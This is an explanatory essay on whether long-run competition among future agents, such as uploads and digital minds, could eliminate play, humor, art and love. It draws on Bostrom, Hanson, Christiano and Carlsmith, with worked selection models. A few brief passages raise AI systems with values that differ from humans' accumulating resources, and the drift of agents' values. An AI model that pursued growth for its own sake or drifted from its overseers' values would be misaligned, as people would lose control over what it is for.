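# Could competition eliminate play, humor, art and love?

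## The argument that competition could end play, humor, art and love

People play, joke, make music and fall in love largely because they want to. An activity that people value for its own sake is a eudaimonic activity, from a Greek word for a flourishing life. A eudaimonic agent is a person, firm, piece of software or anything else that pursues goals and spends some of its resources on such activities. A rival could put the same time and resources into growth. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) asked whether eudaimonic activities would survive long competition among future agents, and concluded that nobody has good grounds for confidence that they would.

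He called the scenario "All-Work-And-No-Fun". In it, technology advances and intelligent beings multiply, but much of what gives their lives value becomes rare or disappears. His list of what could be lost includes humor, love, games, art, sex, dancing, conversation, philosophy, literature, scientific discovery, food and drink, friendship, parenting and sport. He argued that people enjoy these things because the dispositions behind them helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but that those dispositions may not remain useful. The agents who spread fastest in some future economy might do nothing except "non-stop high-intensity drudgery" to improve a measure of output in the eighth decimal place.

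Bostrom paired this scenario with another, the "Mindless Outsourcers", in which competing minds hand one mental function after another to specialized modules until nobody conscious remains. The loss of consciousness is a separate subject, because a world of all work and no fun could still be full of conscious workers.

### The premises

Bostrom had already sketched the reasoning in eleven steps in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he called it a "suggestive narrative" and no proof. Its core comes down to four premises:

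1. The activities cost something. Each is a costly activity, meaning that it uses time, energy or resources, or adds risk, when these could have gone to growth.
2. Agents vary. Some skip the activities or spend less on them, and their descendants or copies inherit the habit.
3. The variants that skip the activities spread faster. They have higher fitness, which is how well a type of agent spreads relative to its rivals, by descendants, copies or resources controlled.
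4. Nothing stops the spread.

If all four hold, eudaimonic agents dwindle and the world passes to fitness-maximizers, agents that spend everything on survival and spread.

The premise that agents vary is easy to accept. Bostrom's main example of a future agent is the upload, a human mind run as software, which could copy itself. He thought some people alive now would happily upload, copy themselves many times and give up leisure if it helped them spread. Each copy would share this attitude, so a handful of such people would be enough to start the process. In a 2016 Econlib piece criticizing the economist Robin Hanson's book about uploads, the economist Bryan Caplan suggested that employers who copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humanity would pick "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". New traits also need not come from copying errors. Bostrom noted in *Existential Risks* that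 agents that can foresee which traits will win can rewrite themselves straight away, before any rival overtakes them.

The argument's weak point is the claim that agents who skip these activities spread faster. This does not follow from the fact that the activities take time and resources. If an hour of play makes an agent more inventive for the rest of the day, an agent who skips it falls behind. Bostrom recognized this in 2002, when he wrote that play evolved in humans and other primates, so it was presumably adaptive and in that sense productive. Such a benefit is a hidden function, meaning that it raises fitness although those who do the activity do not do it for that reason. Bostrom worried that an activity could lose its hidden function.

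Eudaimonic agents may not have to lose even if their activities have no function. Bostrom's own remedy was a world order strong enough to change which ways of life succeed. Another response, the strategy-stealing reply, is that agents with good values can copy any winning strategy and enjoy the gains later. Joe Carlsmith (2025) credits this reply to Paul Christiano in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*.

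In a recent talk, Carlsmith restates the worry by comparing extreme competition to a very demanding employer who gives staff just enough vacation to keep them working. Such competition might allow leisure and beauty only to the same extent. He expects machines to outdo biological humans at almost every kind of work in the long run, but he does not think this settles the matter, because humans could in principle lose every job while human values still determined what the work was for. Parents who hire a security guard for their children do none of the guarding, but it is still done because they care about their children. Bostrom's argument would then be about whether agents who want play and love in the world are outcompeted by agents who want only to grow.

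### Why competition has not already done this

Competition has gone on for billions of years without eliminating activities such as parties. Part of Bostrom's explanation is that humans are in what he called an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that their dispositions evolved in an older environment and do not maximize offspring in the present one. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would probably do best to donate to every sperm bank that would accept him. Hardly any men want to, because people evolved a desire for sex and a fondness for children, but most did not evolve a strong desire for reproductive success itself.

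Birth rates support Bostrom's point, since people have far fewer children than they could. The average number of children per woman worldwide has fallen from almost 5 in 1950 to 2.2, according to Our World in Data's *Which countries have fertility rates above or below the "replacement level"?*. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. In an August 2026 paper covered by Kurs' *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* (2026), Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick concluded that humanity has probably just dropped below the rate at which it replaces itself. As far as they know, this had never happened before, even in wars or pandemics. The UN's central projection puts the drop about two decades away, as IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026) points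 out, but the disagreement hardly matters for Bostrom's argument.

He did not expect this to last if technology and society somehow stayed as they are. People would slowly evolve either a direct desire for many children or a strong aversion to birth control, or a culture that favored large families would spread sooner. He cited the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control, whose women had nine children on average.

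The disequilibrium explains small families but, as Bostrom noted, not dancing. People in the Pleistocene, whose dispositions did suit their surroundings, already did many of these apparently useless things. So the activities are probably not just a symptom of modern comfort that selection has yet to remove. They must have improved fitness somehow, or at least not reduced it much. They may be costly signals, displays that others believe because those who lack the advertised quality could not produce them, though Bostrom doubted that future agents would need such displays.

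### How fast copying could push income down to subsistence

Wealth also shelters costly activities today. Income per head grows at roughly the growth rate of the economy minus the growth rate of the population, and for about two centuries the economy has grown faster. Thomas Malthus, an English economist writing around 1800, had expected people to respond to extra income by having more children until wages fell back. Bostrom attributes the escape from this pattern to two limits on population growth. People want fewer children than they could have, and human reproduction is slow, since a couple can produce only about one child a year, who then needs some fifteen years to reach sexual maturity.

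Uploads would have neither brake. A copy is an adult from its first moment, and Bostrom put the potential doubling time of an upload population at days or less. No plausible economy could grow that fast. If an economy doubled every month, far faster than any in history, while its population doubled every week, income per head would fall by about nine tenths in the first month. A guaranteed minimum income program would go bankrupt if anyone could create new claimants at will. Expansion into space would not help for long, because even at the speed of light the territory within reach grows only as a power of elapsed time, while unchecked copying increases the population exponentially.

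The economics behind this argument came from *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994), which works through the case of an uploaded contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which will start with no possessions and no clients. She agrees if its wages would cover a life worth living. If wages are high enough, the copy can even borrow the price of its own hardware and pay it back. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, until the wage for contract law has dropped to the lowest she will accept on a copy's behalf. Even if most uploads find this repugnant and refuse, a few willing ones can fill the whole market, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers could end up as copies of one person.

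That first fall in wages stops at the lowest pay people will tolerate. Hanson argued that this minimum would then fall too, because the uploads who accept the lowest pay would make the most copies and their values would become common. Investors would speed this up by seeking out candidates with extreme and pliable values from the start. Wages would finally stop falling at subsistence, which he defined as the point where any further cut in living standards would reduce a worker's output so much that the worker could not afford even the lower standard.

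Subsistence, as defined here, can include more than the word suggests. Hanson expected selection to remove "frills" that do not increase long-run productivity on balance, but he listed leisure among the things an upload lineage might invest in, along with new skills and new copies. If a worker needs rest, jokes or company to keep working well, they are part of subsistence, just as electricity is. Low income removes the slack that lets people indulge in useless pleasures, but which pleasures are useless is a separate question.

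This kind of poverty doesn't have to be miserable either. Bostrom pointed out, in a passage from his book *Superintelligence* reprinted as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2014), that virtual surroundings are cheap, so uploads on the lowest wages might work in mountaintop palaces. They might feel joyfully eager or sullenly anxious, depending on which mood is most productive, but even those who enjoy their work might never play.

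Later versions of the argument don't depend on uploaded humans. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, made the same case for digital minds in general. If producers keep adding minds and hardware until a mind's wage barely covers its cost, wages could fall toward what a machine needs to subsist, which may be too little for a human to live on. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that technological progress could hold human wages steady or even raise them for a while, with wages falling later, when progress slows and land and energy become scarce. Both arguments concern wages, but people can live on other income. Hanson expected total wealth to grow, so that people who owned diverse assets could stop working and still get richer. A leisured class could therefore survive the collapse in wages, though its share of total wealth could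 shrink.

### Displacement and dilution

Rivals can outcompete an agent in two ways. In displacement, they take over its resources until it dies out, as usually happens to a species that meets a more efficient competitor. In dilution, the agent survives and may even prosper, but its share of the total keeps shrinking. For example, if eudaimonic agents and their rivals start with equal wealth, and the eudaimonic agents' wealth grows by 2 percent a year while their rivals' grows by 3 percent, then after 500 years the eudaimonic agents are about 20,000 times richer than when they started but own less than 1 percent of the combined wealth.

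Whether eudaimonic agents are only diluted or go extinct depends largely on property rights. With near-perfect enforcement, they keep what they own and are only diluted. Bostrom doubted that such enforcement would hold in the long run, particularly over cosmic distances, and feared that they would go extinct without it.

He counted even dilution as a disaster, even if nobody loses anything they had, because fitness-maximizers would get first to the matter, sunlight and space that nobody yet owns, and would use up what eudaimonic agents could have turned into lives with love and music in them. In 2002 he had been less sure, and wrote that dilution "may or may not" qualify as an existential disaster depending on how much potential went to waste. In the 2004 paper he also allowed that agents with no interest in play could do good on balance if they enlarged the total stock of resources, because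 what matters is how much eudaimonic agents end up with, and their percentage is only a rough guide to that. The shrinking share in the example above is therefore a tragedy if the rivals grew by seizing empty territory first, but it may be no loss if they grew by making things that eudaimonic agents could buy.

Hanson accepts much of the forecast but disputes how bad the outcome would be. In 1994 he told readers who did not want to be copied to get used to the idea of "leaving a rich but marginalized lineage". In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, he compares people who recoil from such a future to parents who disown a child too hastily, and notes that foragers often despised the farming way of life, as farmers did the industrial one. He asks people to study their likely descendants' lives in detail before rejecting them. More recently,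 in *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, he again expects selection to pull the cultures of digital minds quickly away from human ones, and objects to those who see all value as lost in them. His warning against snobbery toward the future is fair, but it concerns how bad the outcome would be and doesn't settle whether that future would include anything like humor or friendship.

### A case for doubt

Bostrom wrote that his paper "will not claim that this is what will happen", and he saw no strong reason either for or against thinking that future conditions would favor drudgery. He was arguing against what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution can be trusted to go on producing good things because it has produced minds, language and rising living standards.

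Bostrom had two objections to treating past progress as evidence of future progress. First, the past success may have been luck, and the historical record cannot rule this out. If life died out early on 99.9 percent of the planets where it arose, the only observers would be on the remaining planets, and they would still see a long history of progress. Second, even if the rise of intelligence was close to inevitable, the trend could reverse once conditions change. Some of his readers have been gloomier. In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Kaj Sotala (2012) expected every attempt to steer evolution to fail and humanity to vanish, possibly within his lifetime, but Bostrom's argument does not support that much confidence.

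The same history can also support the opposite conclusion. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), a published talk, traces human values to Malthusian competition, the process that produced all of life's complexity. If harsh competition produced creatures who love and play, more of it would not necessarily eliminate those traits. Bostrom also thinks these dispositions were once adaptive, so the disagreement is about whether future competition will resemble past competition closely enough to preserve them. That can only be settled for each activity separately, by asking three questions.

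The threat that competition poses to play or art depends on whether the activity raised fitness. If it never did, it has survived as a side effect of something else or because it took too little effort to matter, and fiercer competition directly threatens it. If it had a hidden function, an agent that drops it loses that function's benefits.

Play, humor, art and love may not last if the conditions that made them useful change. Sotala describes an experiment from 1967 in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman let viral RNA copy itself in a dish of raw materials, moved some of the strands to a fresh dish, and repeated the process. In the dish the RNA only had to replicate, so it lost bases that the virus had needed for other tasks, such as making a protein coat. After 74 generations it had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220. Parenting could disappear for the same reason. Hanson expected children to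 be a poor investment among uploads, who can copy a trained adult instead, though he thought the desire for children might be the hardest human value to change.

Competition would favor a substitute that provided the same benefit as play, humor, art or love with fewer resources, even where that benefit still mattered. One commenter on the 2026 talk, in the discussion at *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, argued that a sufficiently capable AI would need neither curiosity nor play, because it could work out when exploring or practicing was useful and do it strategically. The same commenter cares whether real friendship exists in the distant future, and does not count strategic cooperation as friendship, however well it works.

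## Selection models: when a small cost removes an activity, and when it does not

Bostrom's argument requires that agents who skip play, humor, art and love spread faster than agents who don't, but he did not say how much faster. A tiny disadvantage can reduce a playful lineage to almost nothing or leave it nearly as large as its rivals, depending on how long growth lasts and what limits it. The numbers in the models below are illustrations, not forecasts.

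### Two lineages

Suppose two lineages of agents start with equal holdings and both earn 5 percent a year. One reinvests everything. The other spends 2 percent of its returns on play and reinvests the rest, so it grows at 4.9 percent. With continuous compounding, the playful lineage has about 0.37 times as much as its rival after 1,000 years, and about 0.000045 times as much after 10,000. If it spends 20 percent of its returns on play, it grows at 4 percent and has about 0.000045 times as much as its rival after 1,000 years.

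The playful lineage keeps getting richer. Even at 4.9 percent growth, its holdings multiply by about 2 × 10²¹ in the first 1,000 years. This is therefore dilution, though it could become displacement later, because a rival with 22,000 times as much might decide to take the rest.

If a lineage spends a share *s* of its returns, and returns are *r* a year, then after *t* years it has e^(−*srt*) times as much as a rival that spends nothing. The rival has meanwhile grown by a factor of *G* = e^(*rt*), so the ratio equals *G*^(−*s*). For a given *s*, the ratio therefore depends only on how much the rival grows in total, however many years that takes. Each time the rival doubles, a lineage that spends 2 percent of its returns on play shrinks by about 1.4 percent relative to the rival.

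Play might also raise returns. If it raises them by a fraction *b*, the playful lineage grows at *r*(1 − *s*)(1 + *b*) and keeps up with a lineage that does not play as long as *b* is at least *s*/(1 − *s*). Play that takes 2 percent of returns has to raise them by 2.04 percent, from 5 percent to about 5.1 percent. Play that takes 20 percent has to raise them by 25 percent.

Even if play has a hidden function of this kind, a cheaper substitute can still displace it. Suppose play costs 2 percent of returns and raises them by 10 percent. The playful lineage then grows at 5.39 percent and easily outgrows a rival that doesn't play. But if another lineage gets the same benefit from something that costs 1 percent, it grows at 5.445 percent. After 1,000 years the playful lineage has 58 percent as much as this competitor, and after 10,000 years it has 0.4 percent as much.

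### Fixed budgets and luck

So far play has taken a constant share of returns. If the playful lineage instead spends the same amount each year, equal to 2 percent of its first year's returns, its holdings fall to 98 percent of its rival's and stay there, because the expense soon becomes a trivial share of its income.

People may behave a little like this. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term future, points out that self-interested wants typically have quickly diminishing returns, so each extra unit of consumption adds less for someone who already has a lot. A family of rich owners whose numbers stay the same could therefore play as much as it likes and barely fall behind. Uploads who spread by copying themselves don't have this advantage, because every copy needs its own time off, so the total time off grows with the population.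 Some wants may also never be satisfied, such as Forethought's example of wanting more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has.

Luck can hide a small disadvantage for a long time. Suppose each lineage's returns vary randomly and independently from year to year, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The gap caused by play grows in proportion to time, while the typical gap caused by luck grows only with the square root of time, so the gap caused by play eventually becomes larger. This takes about 20,000 years if play lowers annual returns by 0.1 percentage points, and about 200 years if it lowers them by 1 percentage point. If thousands of playful lineages compete with thousands of austere ones, luck mostly averages out within each group and the disadvantage shows up much sooner.

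### Growth that ends

The figure for 10,000 years assumes impossible growth. At 5 percent a year, holdings would multiply by about 10²¹⁷ in that time, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Value might grow for longer than the stock of matter does, but if a fixed stock of resources can yield only limited wealth, growth in income per head must eventually stop, as Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*.

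Suppose growth stops when the faster lineage has multiplied its holdings by 10⁸⁰, which takes about 3,700 years at 5 percent a year. A lineage that spent 2 percent of its returns on play then has about 2.5 percent as much as its rival. If growth stops at a factor of 10⁴⁰, the playful lineage has 16 percent as much. The table shows the playful lineage's holdings as a fraction of its rival's for three levels of spending on play.

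| Share of returns spent on play | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | If growth stops at a factor of 10⁸⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 2% | 0.37 | 0.000045 | 0.025 |
| 20% | 0.000045 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 10⁻¹⁶ |

When growth has a limit, how much a lineage spends on an activity matters far more than it would if growth continued forever. A lineage that spends a five-hundredth of its returns on play does fine, while one that spends a fifth ends up with almost nothing, even though growth stops.

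If every resource then has an owner and property rights hold, each lineage's share of the resources stays fixed. The playful lineage can spend its whole income on play without falling further behind, as long as it doesn't sell its assets, because its rival has no unclaimed resources left to expand into.

### Expansion through space

Exponential growth is also the wrong model for an expansion limited by speed. Once ships travel close to the speed of light, extra investment hardly makes them faster. If two lineages expand in separate directions and one is 1 percent slower, it gets 99 percent as far. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, it ends up with 0.99³, or about 97 percent, of the other's volume. Even a lineage that is 20 percent slower gets about half the volume of the faster one.

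The result is very different if the faster lineage can go around or past the slower one. Suppose they start a distance *D* apart, ships fly in straight lines, and whoever reaches a place first keeps it. The slower lineage then gets only a sphere of space around its home. If it is slower by a small fraction *δ*, the sphere is about *D*/*δ* across. A lineage that started ten light-years from its rival and flew 1 percent slower would get a region about 1,000 light-years across, which is small even compared with the Milky Way.

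Enclosure takes time, though, and the reachable universe is finite because cosmic expansion carries distant galaxies out of reach. If ships can get about ten billion light-years from home, two lineages that start ten light-years apart will both keep a large share as long as their speeds differ by less than about one part in a billion. If they start in neighboring galaxies, 2.5 million light-years apart, their speeds can differ by about one part in 4,000.

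These limits are strict if play slows the ships down. They hardly matter if a lineage can expand at full speed and play later.

### Expanding first and playing later

Carl Shulman made the earliest argument of this kind that Assadi knows of in 2012. He imagined two civilizations that begin to colonize space at about the same time. One wants to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, and the other only wants to spread. Both send out probes that build more probes wherever they land.

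Such a probe needs engines, fuel, a factory and an enormous store of technical data. Shulman estimated that an instruction to create happy lives later, or to obey orders that arrive later, might add a billionth to the stored data and slow the probe by a trillionth. Over ten billion light-years, the happier civilization would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, which is less than the effect of meteorites or uneven gaps between stars. The difference in speed is also far too small for the faster civilization to enclose the happier one.

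The happier civilization would have to be as ruthless as its rival at first. It would burn a whole solar system for fuel if that won enough extra territory, and it would stop only when too little unclaimed territory remained to make this worthwhile. Hanson agreed that a patient enough civilization could do this, but thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

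Paul Christiano made the argument more general in 2013, when writing about altruism and the fear that further evolution would eliminate empathy and leave only self-interest. Tomasik (2013) quotes the main steps in *The Future of Darwinism*. Anyone who cares about the future has reason to survive, gather resources and fend off attackers, whatever they want the resources for. Someone who wants a universe full of happy people will not begin by making people happy while a rival who wants a universe full of his own copies expands unchecked. Both will expand, so selection does not favor the selfish one.

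Christiano concluded that natural selection favors patience. Patient investors earn higher returns and end up with much of the wealth. People who care more about the future may have more children as a way to influence it. People who care what government will look like in 100 years use their political influence to shape that future government, while others use theirs to win today.

History doesn't look much like this, and Christiano gave two reasons. First, animals, mostly including humans, follow drives rather than working backward from distant goals. They spread because they have a drive to spread, and if they also have a drive to play, they will play even when waiting would let their descendants play far more. Second, people pass on their values poorly. Children grow up with values of their own, and a charitable foundation has to hire new staff, so its values gradually drift back toward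 those of the people it can recruit. Christiano expected both obstacles to shrink if people could build machines that plan far ahead and choose the values of the next generation directly.

The reply was later named after the strategy-stealing argument in game theory, which shows that one player cannot be at a disadvantage because that player could copy the other's winning strategy. Christiano discussed it in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019), which quotes another writer's 2017 post.

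### What patience costs

Applied to play or love, the reply means that nobody enjoys them during the race except where they help to win it. In the example where growth stops after 3,700 years, a lineage that gives up play throughout finishes with 40 times as much as one that spends 2 percent on it. An agent that cares equally about all times should give up play during the race if the period afterward lasts millions of years. But for those who live and die during the race, life is much like that in Bostrom's all-work world.

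Patience also protects only some preferences. Christiano expected preferences about "what happens to me" to die out and preferences about society in the very long run to take over. Wanting to dance tonight or to be with a particular person is a preference about oneself in the near future. The surviving agents would be those who want dancing to exist millions of years from now, and they need not enjoy it themselves.

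The taste for play would also have to survive a long period without use. Suppose that in each generation, one in a thousand of the lineage's members who still have it lose it, and nobody regains it. After 1,000 generations 37 percent still have it, and after 10,000 only 0.0045 percent. The figures match those in the first growth example because both processes remove about a thousandth at each step. The race would not correct this loss, because an agent that has forgotten what the resources were for can gather them just as well.

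Digital agents could prevent some of this. Bostrom thought that error-correcting codes could make copying mistakes negligible, and that an upload could check that a copy is identical to the original before running it. He was less confident about changes that come from learning, new abilities or combining parts of different minds, because they may be impossible to predict. To guard against these, he suggested "safety pacts", in which an agent gives trusted others, possibly including a copy of itself, the power to undo any change that its earlier self would have rejected. This might work for centuries, but only if the overseers kept their own values intact for that long.

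Tomasik partly agrees with Christiano. He finds it plausible that altruists who plan strategically for the far future will remain competitive, so selection may not eliminate pure altruism. But he expects much of today's altruism to disappear, because it comes from emotions that are by-products of evolution and serve no long-term plan. This objection applies at least as strongly to humor and art, which most people enjoy without any such plan.

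He also doubts that patience gives altruists much of an edge. Companies and governments with shorter horizons can still be very strategic, and he doesn't see how thinking about events a million years away would help anyone displace them. Egoists can be patient too, particularly if they expect to live forever. Forethought similarly notes that patient values may be selfish or rest on a misguided ideology. It adds that patient values may not have time to win if people soon make the decisions that matter and those decisions last.

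The patient agents may also be hard to build. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that the argument depends on machines that plan far ahead and keep their values, and that the ones humans can build in time may be too inefficient to survive against other designs. Christiano later worried that people would hand their resources to AI systems with different values because doing so seemed like a good idea at the time. Selection would then favor those systems even if everyone knew how to build better ones.

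Given these objections, strategy-stealing is a reason to think only that some eudaimonic agents could keep up if they plan well. It offers little protection to people who play, joke and fall in love simply because they feel like it.

### Races that agreements can stop, and rivals they cannot

In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith separates two problems that he thinks people often confuse. One is the negative-sum race, in which competition leaves everyone worse off than some available alternative would. In an arms race, both sides build large arsenals because each fears the other, although both would rather keep small ones and spend the money on other things. In a race to colonize space, everyone might waste huge amounts of fuel trying to get there first.

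Agreements can in principle fix this, because everyone wants them to succeed. If two lineages have given up play only because each fears falling behind the other, they can agree to each spend 2 percent of their returns on it. Both then grow at 4.9 percent, and their shares stay equal. Laws that limit working hours have a similar aim. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such cases, partly because better technology may make agreements easier to reach and keep.

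A rival that wants growth for its own sake is a harder problem. Carlsmith calls such values "locust-like", a word he regretted because it makes these beings sound like pests. A locust-like agent might arrive in a galaxy and burn most of it to reach the next galaxy 1 percent faster. An agent that wanted to turn the galaxy into anything, even paperclips, would see this as a terrible waste and would gladly sign a treaty against it. The locust-like agent has no reason to sign, because it wants to burn resources to grow. Hanson thinks that selection will eventually produce descendants who value fitness directly.

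Copying the strategy doesn't solve the problem either, because delaying play until after expansion works only if the expansion leaves resources for it. If keeping up requires burning 99 percent of every galaxy, a lineage that wants to fill galaxies with music can match its rival's speed, but it will have only 1 percent of its territory left for music.

Carlsmith lists other advantages that bad values might have. Some agents are willing to lie, steal, or use strategies that cause great suffering. Agents who want to protect frail biological humans give their enemies a weak point to attack. Agents who don't care whether their descendants share their values save the effort of making sure, and less reflective agents may move faster. Each of these could matter for love or friendship. For example, an agent who will not abandon a companion is at a disadvantage against one who has no companions.

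Some members of his audience thought he was too worried. One commenter put the chance that space favors defenders at about 80 percent. Distances are huge, and attackers have to bring everything with them, so whoever reaches a place first could hold it with few resources. By this estimate, letting locust-like agents run free would lose about 20 percent of the future's value in expectation. The commenter conceded that the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets, so defending them would take a lot of resources. Defense also protects only territory that a lineage has already reached, so it doesn't help a lineage that arrives last everywhere.

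Another objection was that Carlsmith can always pick a value system designed to beat any given set of good values. He agreed that this was a bit of a cheat and took some comfort from it, because only some of the possible values appear in real competition, and the most dangerous ones may never appear. When someone pointed out that no full locusts exist today, he answered that there is still pressure in that direction, because agents who start to value power or resources for their own sake may gain an advantage.

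A locust-like world might also be less empty than the name suggests. Its inhabitants would need to build spaceships, solve new problems and keep learning. They might cooperate because it benefits them, and no single way of life need dominate, because strategies can beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Carlsmith takes these possibilities seriously, but he doubts that such a world would preserve everything people care about. Cooperating for personal benefit gives nobody a reason to be kind to the weak, for instance, and he does not find missiles very beautiful, even when they work well. He still thinks the risk of unlimited competition turning out very badly is high enough to justify some limits.

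### What could stop selection

Bostrom saw two ways to stop fitness-maximizers from taking over. The more direct one is to prevent them from arising, but he ruled this out as the main strategy. Some people alive today have the attitudes needed to be fitness-maximizers, and he saw no ethical way to remove them from the population. New fitness-maximizers could also appear whenever agents learned or changed. Preventing that might require an unchanging society with no experiments, which he considered undesirable in itself.

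Alternatively, a society could change which ways of life succeed. Laws and institutions already influence this, and they could tax activities that threaten eudaimonic agents and subsidize the agents themselves. Bostrom preferred this to a ban, which would forfeit the useful things that fitness-maximizers can produce. In the first growth example, a 2 percent tax on the austere lineage's returns would lower its growth to 4.9 percent, the same as the playful lineage's. If play cost 20 percent of returns, the tax would have to be 20 percent.

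It may seem odd to subsidize something that people already want. Nobody taxes investment today to make sure that people go to enough parties. Bostrom gave three reasons why a free market might still provide too little play, love and art in the long run:

1. Property rights may fail. Powerful fitness-maximizers could rob eudaimonic agents openly or get governments to pass laws in their own favor.
2. Eudaimonic agents may change their minds or have descendants who don't share their tastes. Unless equally many agents change in the other direction, their numbers will fall.
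3. The survival of eudaimonic agents is a public good, meaning that everyone who wants it benefits whether or not they paid for it. A million people might all want such agents to exist in the distant future, but each knows that one contribution makes almost no difference and spends the money on something else.

The last of these would be a problem even without theft or changing tastes. It concerns the wish for play to exist in the distant future, which strategy-stealing depends on. People can buy enough play for themselves and still fail to provide for its survival.

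A country could not solve the problem alone. If it taxed its austere lineages and spent the money on play, it would grow at 4.9 percent, while a neighbor that did neither would grow at 5 percent. Selection would then act among countries instead of lineages. Bostrom added that a country that expected to be overtaken might cut back on play long before it happened.

He therefore concluded that only a "singleton", his term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. With no outside competitors, it could be less productive than possible and still survive. To keep its colonies from becoming competitors, it could delay wide expansion into space until it knew how to build colonists who would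 obey its basic laws and pass that obedience on.

Bostrom also considered a war over resources in a world without a singleton. He thought alliances would probably include both eudaimonic agents and fitness-maximizers. If advanced agents could commit themselves permanently to an alliance, some eudaimonic agents might end up on the winning side with their safety guaranteed. The result would amount to a singleton anyway, and he thought war a wasteful and dangerous way to reach it.

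Assadi names more ways out. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, and argues that any of three conditions could prevent this:

1. A world government could ban practices that bring a competitive advantage but that people don't want.
2. Strong coordination among many parties could do the same without a central authority.
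3. A strong advantage for defenders could let each group ignore its competitors.

His example of coordination is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s the fishers limited the number of licenses and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places and moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. They watched one another and needed no outside enforcer. Countries have coordinated in a similar way to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

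An agreement to protect play would be harder to check, because a lineage could secretly work through its holidays. Assadi discusses technical aids, such as deposits that a party forfeits if it cheats, or robots that rivals build together to enforce a treaty. He also describes a 2015 programming contest that shows how such aids can fail. Contestants had to write harmless-looking software for nuclear inspections that secretly helped one side cheat. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

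Defense has protected uncompetitive ways of life before. Some of the Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean remained hunter-gatherers while farmers displaced other hunter-gatherers from most of the world's good land, because for a long time no farmers could reach the islands by ship. In the far future, the expansion of the universe could similarly isolate groups of galaxies from one another. But a lineage would have to keep its territory and its tastes until then, and Assadi points out that people may be unwilling to give up consumption now for benefits so far in the future.

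Assadi uses the three conditions to set a lower limit on the probability of an evolutionary future. If such a future is unavoidable when none of the conditions holds, its probability is at least the chance that there will be no world government, times the chance that coordination then fails too, times the chance that defenders then have no strong advantage either. If each of these chances is 70 percent, the lower limit is about 34 percent. For the limit to fall below 1 percent, three equal chances would each have to be under about 22 percent. Assadi offers no estimate of his own, but he thinks ruling this future out would be a serious mistake.

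The formula doesn't give the probability of a world without play. An evolutionary future, as Assadi defines it, is one that nobody chose, and it could still be full of jokes and friendship if these helped agents compete. A world government might have no interest in protecting them, and it might not last. Even a million years of rule would cover only a tiny part of the time that life on Earth has left.

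Bostrom, Assadi and Carlsmith are all uneasy about central control as a remedy. Bostrom warned that a singleton could become a permanent, worldwide tyranny. Assadi quotes Caplan, who argued that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might even make it more stable. Carlsmith compares rulers who suppress every possible future rival to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Even well-meant control could end growth, discovery and experiment, and those who ask for it may not get the version they wanted. Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that the best futures would require a good deal of control over competition, at least where locust-like values are concerned.

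## Theories of what play, humor, art and love are for

Biologists, psychologists and economists have proposed hidden functions for play, humor, art and love, usually several for each, and they disagree about most of these functions. The theory they have applied most widely is costly signaling.

### Displays that others believe

Suppose an agent gains 10 units of something useful, such as income, if others believe it is able. Anyone can claim to be able, so the claim alone convinces nobody. A hard display, such as improvising a long poem, takes effort worth 4 units for an able agent and 12 for an unable one. Only the able agent improvises, because it gains 6 units overall while the unable agent would lose 2. Listeners can therefore trust the poem as evidence of ability, even if they have no other use for it.

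The economist Michael Spence modeled this for hiring in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his example, workers are worth either 1 or 2 to an employer, who cannot tell them apart. Education teaches them nothing, but *y* units of it cost the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers choose no education if 2 − *y*\* is below 1, and the more productive ones choose *y*\* units if 2 − *y*\*/2 is above 1, so any threshold between 1 and 2 separates the two groups.

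Convention therefore partly determines how much the productive workers waste. With a threshold of 1.1, each of them spends 0.55 on education, and with a threshold of 1.9, each spends 0.95 for the same trust. Signaling can even leave everyone worse off. If half the workers are of each kind and the threshold is 1.5, the productive ones keep 1.25 after paying for their education, while all workers would earn 1.5 if nobody could signal.

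In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi made a similar proposal about animals. He argued that peahens trust a peacock's tail because it makes its owner easier to catch, and only a strong male can survive with such a handicap. Many biologists doubted this until *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (Grafen, 1990) gave it a mathematical form. In the model, a male has a true quality *q*, which females cannot see. He chooses a level of advertising *a*, from which females infer a perceived quality *p*. Honest advertising requires that more advertising lowers a male's fitness if nothing else changes, and that higher perceived quality raises it. The fitness lost through a little more advertising, relative to the fitness gained from slightly higher perceived quality, must also be smaller for better males.

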